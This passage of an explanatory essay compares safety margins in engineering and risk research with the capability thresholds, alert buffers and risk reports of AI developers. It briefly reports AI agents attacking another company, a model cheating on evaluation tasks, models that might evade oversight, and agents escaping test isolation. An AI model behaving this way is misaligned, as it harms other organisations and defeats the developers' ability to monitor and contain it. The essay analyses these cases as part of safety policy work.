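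Winston, Maheshri and Mannering followed drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992, as airbags were becoming common. They concluded, Purdue News reported, that changes in driving were enough to cancel the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. Carmakers called the sample of 1,307 drivers and 614 accidents too small and said the findings contradicted their own, according to Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again*. The carmakers had an interest in defending their products, but 614 accidents are not many once researchers divide them by type of car and driver. These drivers had also chosen their cars, unlike the taxi drivers in Munich.

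Larger data sets suggest that compensation is often incomplete. Kahane and Dang examined US crashes from 1995 to 2007 for the federal road safety agency in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009). Anti-lock brakes reduced the overall crash rate by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for light trucks and vans. Their net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero because an increase in fatal run-off-road crashes offset decreases in fatal collisions with pedestrians and, on wet roads, with other vehicles. An operator who looked only at the total number of fatal crashes would think the brakes had no effect.

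If wearing a seat belt makes drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die when more drivers buckle up. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), compared deaths across US states as belt use changed and found no significant evidence of this. Greater belt use reduced total deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. Their data cover deaths and belt use, so they don't show how safe drivers felt.

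The difference may arise because drivers can feel better brakes working whenever they stop hard, but a seat belt does very little until there is a crash. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, noted that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure cause people to adapt to it. If this explanation is right, a crane crew would be more tempted to use the margin between its 8-tonne cap and the 10-tonne rating, which it can read on a chart, than the hidden strength of the hook.

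### Limits and alarms that people discount

Anti-lock brakes give drivers extra protection without requiring them to do anything differently. An advisory speed is closer to the crane's cap, because road engineers are asking drivers to stay below a limit that most cars could exceed safely. US engineers often set these speeds for bends with a ball-bank indicator, a curved tube containing a ball that moves sideways as the car corners. On faster roads they traditionally chose the speed at which the ball reached 10 degrees, a criterion from the 1930s.

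The 2009 edition of the federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* states that drivers often exceed the advisory speeds posted on bends by 7 to 10 miles per hour. It raised the ball-bank indicator reading used to set those speeds to 12 degrees for speeds of 35 miles per hour and above, with larger angles for slower bends. The sideways grip a car needs rises with the square of its speed, so on a flat bend a driver going 45 where the sign advises 35 needs about 65 percent more grip. Tyres on a dry road can usually supply it. Researchers can't tell from speed measurements whether the driver knows this or has just got away with it many times.

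More realistic signs can mislead drivers who keep adding their old allowance. On a flat bend, the sideways force is roughly proportional to the angle, so a bend signed at 35 under the newer criterion would have been signed at about 32 under the old one, before rounding. A driver who always adds 10 to the sign therefore has less margin on that bend than on one signed at 35 under the old criterion. Drivers can't tell which criterion the engineers used, so while both kinds of sign are in use, they can't reliably judge one kind from experience with the other. Realistic signs improve safety only if drivers believe them enough to stop adding the 10.

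Forecasters face a similar problem with tornadoes. Waiting for better evidence would leave people less time to take shelter, so forecasters issue warnings before they are certain and accept many false alarms, which make up about three-quarters of US tornado warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, with other factors held constant. The study's strength is that it measured actual harm. But it did not observe who took shelter or what people believed, so it only indirectly supports the idea that people had stopped trusting the warnings.

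Later surveys disagree. Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But people's estimates of how often false alarms occurred were related neither to the actual rate nor to whether they took protective action.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves, but those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. The survey relied on people's own reports, and people may report more caution than they show in a storm.

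In 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that season. Dillon reports that Dow and Cutter (1998) found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. Frequent false alarms may reduce trust in some places, but the evidence does not support a general rule that people ignore a warning system once they know it is cautious.

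### Trained crews and organisations

Training does not remove the tendency to mistake luck for skill. The tendency appeared among the NASA staff in Dillon and Tinsley's study and among the risk experts who chose less flood insurance. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace health and safety specialists, claims that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before anything bad happens. That may be true of people whose job is to look for warnings, but it is a practitioner's opinion, and the insurance experiment shows that expertise in risk is not enough to prevent the mistake.

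Pilots also judge decisions by how they turned out. In *Understanding the past*, Walmsley and Gilbey (2019) had pilots assess decisions about flying in bad weather, and found that they interpreted close calls much like flights that ended well. But reading about the different outcomes did not appear to affect the pilots' own later decisions, although the study was large enough to detect such an effect. A trained crew may therefore misjudge a past flight without taking more risk on the next one. In a second study, pilots who had read a flight report overestimated how well they would have predicted the outcome, particularly if the flight had crashed. Pilots have less reason to learn from a crash if they believe they would have predicted it.

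Unlike students in a laboratory, airlines have procedures for learning from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as reported in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. This matches the experiments on resilient and vulnerable near misses. The study used the airlines' safety records, which show what happened to safety afterwards but not what anyone at the airlines believed about the risk.

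The effects in workplaces probably differ in size from those in the laboratory. Liang's players decided alone and received an average bonus of about $2.50, while a crane crew has checklists, a supervisor and much more to lose. An organisation can also use up a margin even when nobody has had a lucky escape, for example when the crane's maintenance planner and its crew each count on the other's caution. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this, because the planner and the crew each see only part of the margin.

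In three studies with MBA students and NASA managers and contractors, short messages that stressed accountability, the project's importance or the need to avoid risk made participants examine near misses more critically. A site manager could apply this by requiring the crew to report every lift above 8 tonnes and what might have gone wrong, even if the load came down safely.

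## What AI developers' rules say about buffers

The buffers in AI developers' safety policies mainly cover what may change before the next test. Developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a test result applies only to the version they tested. A crane hook, by contrast, is much the same from one lift to the next, so a manufacturer can rate the design by breaking thirty of them.

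### How a policy places a buffer

A policy of this kind starts from capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards. In the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, one threshold was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. To set its thresholds, Google identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

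The developer then tests its models for signs of these abilities. Serious tests take time, and a model may keep improving while they run, so the developer sets a lower alert threshold, a test result that triggers a closer assessment before the model reaches the capability threshold. The distance between the two thresholds is the buffer.

Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first measured this distance in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for algorithmic progress. If a new training method is three times as efficient as the old one, a run that uses two units of computation counts as six. Anthropic (2023) promised to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model that had just set off the alert would need about six times its effective compute to reach the level of concern. Google aimed to test at every sixfold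 rise, using tests it was confident a model would set off before it came within a factor of six of the threshold. Both companies also planned to test every three months, because developers keep improving a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples.

| Element | Measured or imposed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Imposed | Judgement about which abilities could lead to severe harm |
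| Test result | Measured | Scores on tasks, which are too low if testers fail to bring out the model's full ability |
| Alert threshold | Mostly imposed | Judgement about which score leaves enough distance |
| Interval between tests | Imposed | A round number of months or a multiple of effective compute |

In the crane example, the breaking load was the most firmly established number and the manager's cap the least. In an AI policy, the equivalent of the breaking load is itself a judgement, because no developer can push a model until it causes a catastrophe and then record the test score at which that happened.

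Anthropic's early tests for autonomy show how much judgement it takes to turn a sixfold buffer into a pass mark. The tasks would take a human expert 2 to 8 hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the alert. Allowing ten tries makes the test sensitive, because a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of passing a task (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably greatly increase a 10 percent success rate with little effort. But it described the 50 percent mark only as a conservative choice that would provide the buffer, which does not explain why half the tasks should correspond to a factor of six.

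### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computation behind leading models grows by 4 to 5 times a year, and that better algorithms contribute roughly another factor of 3. With factors of 5 and 3, effective compute grows 15 times a year. If it grows g times a year, a buffer of size b lasts

months = 12 × ln(b) / ln(g)

so a sixfold buffer lasts about 8 months. If algorithms improve 6 times a year instead of 3, it lasts about 6.

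| Yearly growth in compute and algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Sixfold buffer lasts | Fourfold test interval lasts | Time left after a late alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 5 × 3 | 15 | 7.9 months | 6.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 5 × 6 | 30 | 6.3 months | 4.9 months | 1.4 months |
| Twice the progress of the first row | 81 | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

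The first and last rows use an illustration from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one year, so that 9 becomes 9 × 9. Anthropic worries about this case because AI systems that do AI research might cause it. The buffer would then last half as long, while the developer would probably have more to check.

The last column assumes the worst timing, in which a model falls just short of the alert in one test and its effective compute has risen fourfold by the next. Only a factor of 1.5 then remains before the threshold. In Google's first version, the test interval was as large as the minimum buffer, so with equally bad timing a model could have reached the threshold by the time the alert went off. A developer can keep a model from getting closer to the threshold by pausing training, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to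 do so if a model set off the alert before the required safeguards were ready.

All these durations are rough, and the estimate for algorithms is particularly uncertain. Anthropic also planned to test partway through training because a company's models improve in jumps when it finishes a large training run.

A more basic limitation is that the buffer measures compute, not risk. If effective compute rises sixfold, a model's success rate might rise from 10 to 15 percent on one dangerous task and from 10 to 60 percent on another. The buffer is the same size for both tasks, much as the two machines with a safety factor of 2 had very different chances of failing. Google roughly equates a sixfold rise in compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, but size is no better a measure of risk than compute.

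### Moving the alert threshold

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) no longer includes the sixfold figure in its testing rules. Google now assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases. It reassesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. The alert threshold must still signal when a model might reach a capability threshold before the next assessment. But without a fixed interval between assessments, outsiders cannot work out how large the buffer should be.

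Google may change the alert threshold in either direction. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small, Google can adjust the threshold or test more often. It can also update the alert threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate" if a model sets off the alert but Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold.

There are good reasons to allow this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff set the alert at a score of 50 before they knew much about the test. A model scores 52, and after a long investigation staff estimate that the capability threshold is about 90. Scores have never risen by more than 15 points between assessments, so an alert at 75 would still go off in time. An alert left at 50 would go off for every later model, and staff might stop taking it seriously. In Eckert and colleagues' terms for design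 margins, 25 points that were buffer are now excess.

But those 25 points are spare only if the threshold really is 90. If it is 75, the new alert goes off when the model has already reached it, whereas the old alert would have given 25 points of warning. The original buffer covered both growth between tests and mistakes about where the threshold lay. The imposed margin at nuclear fuel plants serves the second purpose.

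Resets of an alert threshold can also accumulate, as NASA's decisions about its cracked turbine blades did. A developer's staff could raise the threshold each time a model set off the alert and then caused no visible harm. They would be deciding under commercial pressure, often using the same tests that had set off the alert.

The evidence behind a reset therefore matters more than whether a policy permits one. A developer has good reason to reset a threshold if a better test places the model further from it, but a run of uneventful releases is weak evidence. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed the company to replace tests that proved too cautious because they created a buffer larger than sixfold. But it first had to pause training if the next level's safeguards were not ready, confirm that the model was not close to the danger level, and revise the public policy with the board's approval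 before resuming. The passage in which Google allows a reset does not require it to publish the old threshold, the new one or the reasons. If Google records these internally, its staff may lose no information in a reset, but outsiders cannot tell whether the change was well founded or just convenient.

### Why Anthropic dropped its buffer

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer from its policy in October 2024, thirteen months after introducing it. It explains in the policy's changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough for confident predictions about the exact buffer to require.

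The company had also just reviewed its first year under the policy. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish" the sixfold buffer. Staff could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with their techniques, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

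This is direct evidence of an imposed margin that readers could mistake for a measured one. The policy gave a number, but in at least one domain nobody had shown that the tests provided a margin of that size. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own disclosure, so it is probably reliable about what it covers. It does not show that Anthropic's staff were misled, since they knew how they had designed the tests.

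The same review found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as keeping the best of several attempts or asking it to reason step by step. These omissions make a model look less capable than it is, which uses up part of the buffer without anyone noticing. One round of tests also finished three days late. Anthropic concluded that the three-month testing interval encouraged rushed work and extended it to six months. This made each round more thorough but lengthened the period the buffer had to cover.

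### Treating a doubtful model as dangerous

The policy that replaced the buffer put the burden of proof on the developer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the company had to make a case that each notably more capable model was far enough below every capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as though it had passed the threshold. Under such a precautionary classification, a lack of knowledge leads to stronger safeguards.

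To make its case, Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways people could misuse the model, test it with its safety training removed, and estimate informally how much scores would rise before the next round of tests. It also left a margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the following months and made it more capable, but acknowledged that such effects were "very difficult" to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold rise before the safeguards were in place.

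The precautionary rule protects people when tests are inconclusive, but the resulting classification gives little information about the model. Anthropic expected there might be "a substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold and it still could not rule the danger out. A customer who hears that a model has the stronger safeguards cannot tell whether testers found a dangerous ability or merely failed to rule one out. The difference matters because more testing might resolve the uncertainty, whereas a dangerous ability that testers have found requires safeguards that work.

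After choosing caution, Anthropic also had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model was far enough below the next threshold up. It did not have to go back and find out whether the model had really crossed the first threshold.

Google calls its lower thresholds tracked capability levels, and it defines one of them to allow for uncertainty. A model reaches this level when it is good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then has to reassess the remaining risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

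OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The policy covers three areas of dangerous capability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI has applied this framework with a precautionary standard, acting before it had confirmed that a model met a threshold. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It kept testing, and 25 days later *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the threshold. For cyberattacks, the Critical level means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding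 each step.

Such precautions are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The report covers changes made after OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company. A developer that pays this much for precautions on a model it doubts has a reason to find out whether they are necessary, as did the companies that challenged EPA's cautious assumptions.

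### Risk reports in place of a buffer

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model had not reached the threshold at which AI could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one, whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

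Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around such reports. Version 3.4, from July 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must describe the evidence, the safeguards and "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis.

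Anthropic says it made the change partly because AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It also argues that a developer that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful competitors, so it no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what others do. This last reason would apply even if the company could measure risk perfectly.

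Anthropic says its new threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Someone had asked whether constant progress would count if it would have been far slower without AI, and the company decided it would not.

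A company can stay within a sixfold buffer without asking how likely a disaster is, but it must at least attempt an answer to write an honest risk report about the danger that remains. Readers have less to check such a report against, however, and Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's. With a fixed buffer, the company could find a specific failure in its own tests and report it, whereas a weak argument in a risk report is harder to identify as a breach.

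McClellan and North wanted one group of people to describe a risk and another to decide how cautious to be. Anthropic does both, since its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report and decide what to do about it. At least 200 employees see the full text. The company must bring in an outside reviewer if the trust that helps oversee it asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. In other cases the company aims to get outside review.

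### The European safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for a safety margin but doesn't specify a number. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories define tiers for each serious risk, mainly by what a model can do, and must include a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and account for three sources of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, since testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate before. The safeguards may fail if somebody gets round them or switches them off.

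Developers could measure part of this margin. Anthropic's 2025 policy already called for informal forecasts of how a model would do in the next round of tests. Suppose a developer has made nine such forecasts and the worst was 12 points too low. The method that the crane crew used with its photographs would then give a 12-point margin a 1 in 10 chance of being too small, unless a new training technique makes the next model unlike the previous nine. Nobody has comparable data on how often determined attackers will defeat a safeguard that is not yet in use, so that part of the margin will have to remain a judgement.

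The Code's list could also lead a developer to count the same uncertainty more than once. Google's alert thresholds already allow for improvement between assessments, and Google lists "capability improvements after the risk assessment" again among the factors in judging residual risk. A European safety margin would cover the same improvements a third time. The overlap could give extra protection, but each team could also trim its own margin because of the others, like the crane's maintenance planner and crew. A developer can prevent this by recording what each margin is for and how large it is, as fuel plants do.

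### Larger buffers and caps

A developer can enlarge a buffer by setting the threshold well below expert ability. Anthropic's 2025 policy used such a checkpoint for AI research. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours, the company considered it safe to conclude that the model could not replace a researcher either. This reasoning is sound as long as the researcher's job really includes those easier tasks, and it requires no estimate of probability. Once a model passes the checkpoint, the developer can no longer use this argument to show safety and still does not know how far the model is from the real threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, may be sensible for automated research.

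Bank regulation offers a model for linking a buffer to graded restrictions. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank must have core capital worth at least 4.5 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent. A bank that dips into the buffer can stay open but has to limit dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer. National regulators can raise the buffer by up to 2.5 percentage points when lending grows too fast. An AI developer that dips into its buffer could similarly keep selling its current models but postpone larger training runs, and a regulator could widen the buffer when AI progress accelerates.

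The percentages are hard to choose. Bank regulators could look at how much capital banks had lost in past crises, but AI has no record of catastrophes from which to work out how large a buffer should be. Bank losses justified the 2.5 percent figure, so there would be no basis for copying it to AI. The graded restrictions would still be useful, because a developer that can respond mildly to an alert has less reason to argue that the alert was false.

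A cap on training compute would be easier to enforce because compute is measurable. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, have proposed international limits on the size of training runs. But a fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the effective compute of a training run of constant size grows sixfold in about 20 months. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, it takes 12 months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold effective compute constant, and would need an estimate of algorithmic progress to know by how much.

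In November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what their systems do.

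OpenAI proposes perplexity, combined with other tests, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, which Anthropic's first policy gave as a way to track effective compute, so the new measure closely resembles the old one. Developers can measure it precisely, provided they agree on the text and on how to divide it into words. But they cannot tell from a fall from 8 to 7 which dangerous tasks the model has learned to do, and OpenAI accepts that a given score does not guarantee that people can control the system. Whoever sets the limit would be imposing a cap on a well-measured quantity, as the site manager did with 8 tonnes, but without evidence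 like the thirty broken hooks to show where failure begins.

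## What AI testing and deployment records show

Companies that run automated cars record how far the cars drive and how often they crash, so researchers can measure much of the remaining risk directly. Nobody can directly measure the risk of the catastrophes that developers of general AI models are trying to prevent.

### A speed cap for automated cars

The United Nations (2020) set rules in Regulation No. 157 for cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. The rules took effect in January 2021 and capped the automated system at 60 km/h, so drivers could use it mainly in heavy traffic.

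The 60 km/h limit was an imposed margin. Regulators had no crash record from which to derive a figure, because hardly any such cars were in use. Physics did give them a reason to start low. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, even if the system reacts instantly. At the higher speed, its sensors have to recognise an obstacle more than four times as far away, and the car carries 4.7 times as much energy into a crash. But stopping distance grows smoothly with speed, so it gives no reason to choose 60 over 50 or 70.

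Germany proposed raising the 60 km/h cap to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the rules had taken effect. Eleven delegations were broadly in favour. Switzerland objected, partly because it was already reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of the 60 km/h figure, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The cap was a cautious first step, but within three months it had become an assumption behind other rules.

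A working group on higher speeds then studied following distances and ways for a car to slow down when its brakes or sensors work less well than usual. The UN adopted the speed increase, which took effect in January 2023 in the countries that chose to apply it. Werner reports in *UN Regulation extends automated driving up to 130 km/h* that the change built on experience in various countries. Few cars with these systems were on the road by then, so that experience is very unlikely to have included enough driving to measure a rate of serious crashes.

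The case for 130 km/h therefore rested mainly on engineering. If a car has to adjust its speed to how far away its sensors can detect objects, that measured distance partly replaces the fixed speed cap. Power companies made a similar change when they replaced fixed line ratings with ratings that vary with air temperature.

### Counting crashes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, uses police-reported crashes and mileage data to compare 56.7 million miles of this service with human driving. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 percent fewer with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists, according to Human Progress. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85 percent reduction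 in suspected serious injuries.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain because serious crashes are rare. Suppose a fleet has 2 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13. That is an 85 percent reduction, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 98 percent.

Waymo produced the early studies of its own safety, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's taxis crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers, TechSpot reports. But in Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven few miles, its taxis crashed slightly more often than human drivers. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because it volunteers its mileage.

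Waymo also publishes running totals, which show 0.01 serious crashes per million miles for its vehicles and 0.21 for human drivers. According to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo*, the company has now counted 170 million miles.

Even this is too little to measure a death rate. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, the cars would need 275 million miles without a death, at 95 percent confidence. After 170 million miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 per 100 million miles. Measuring a rate of about 1.09 to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the relative error of a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k, which falls to 20 percent at 96 deaths.

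Waymo's limit on where its cars drive is also a cap. The company records miles and crashes inside that limit, so people can still measure the remaining risk there, but the risk outside it is unknown.

### Three models that developers treated as dangerous

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had this capability, though it had not established that it did. Two months later OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

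Newer models soon replaced both systems, and later measurement has neither confirmed nor refuted the caution in these two cases.

OpenAI's caution about GPT-6 Astra led to further tests, which soon placed the model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a finding that restricts its product.

The difference is partly due to what is being tested. A developer can give a model real software in a closed laboratory and see whether it finds unknown flaws. But researchers can't responsibly ask novices to build a biological weapon, so they have to use harmless tasks and guess how well the results carry over.

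### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest such experiment so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks, including growing cells and producing a harmless virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

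The main outcome was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and what subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted.

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

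Of the 76 people without AI, 5 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 77 who had it. Both the planners and the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Developers who set capability thresholds by asking experts rely on the same kind of judgement.

The trial had too few successes, though, to rule out a large effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI cutting people's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

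Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they designed afterwards. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 recorded steps. These results suggest a modest benefit that the final success rates were too low to reveal.

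Participants judged that benefit poorly. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial is weak evidence that Anthropic was more cautious about Opus 4 than the danger required. It does not measure the residual risk, which depends on how many people would try to make a weapon, how many would manage the steps the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and how much harm would follow. The participants used models without the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, so the trial did not test that protection.

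The result applies even less to newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as estimated earlier for leading models, it rose nearly fourfold between the trial's end in August 2025 and its publication in February 2026. Anthropic's first policy would have called for a new round of tests after such a rise. A developer that quoted the upper figure of 2.62 as a limit for a model released in late 2026 would be basing its safety margin on a measurement of older models.

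### When the tests ran out

When a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability, just as a test bench that pulls up to 50 tonnes can't measure the strength of a hook that holds at 50. Researchers call this saturation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of whether a model could do AI research on its own. The company then relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. A survey like this can support a decision, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from the threshold.

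Harder tests can also become unstable because their results depend on how they are scored. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours when attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours under a different scoring rule. An alert set at 40 hours would therefore be triggered under one rule but not the other. Collecting more data would not remove this difference, because it comes from a disagreement about what the test should count.

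METR has also examined Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled. Over about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

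The interval extends well to both sides of 2, so the measurement doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed that line. The policy also compares progress with slightly different baselines, which adds to the doubt. Any value in METR's interval would have triggered an alert set at 1.5. Imprecise measurement is a good reason to keep a buffer, because a buffer triggers action before anyone can be sure the line has been crossed.

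Anthropic had assessed the same danger in its own risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, judging from her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

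In this case, a developer may have passed a threshold without declaring it, which is the opposite of the error that a precautionary classification risks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public has METR's conclusion and little of the evidence for it, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves.

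METR's work also gives a reason to be wary of surveys. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that they were on average about 12 times as productive with it as without AI, but the company's measured rate of progress had only roughly doubled. Some gap is expected, because individual output and benchmark progress are different quantities and much research time goes into waiting for experiments to finish, but this gap is too large for either measure to substitute for the other.

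### Agents that left their tests

To learn the most dangerous things a model can do, developers often test it without the safeguards of the public version. Isolation is then the main protection, just as a manufacturer that tests hooks until they break relies on a strong cage around the test bench. In 2026 several groups discovered that their isolation had failed.

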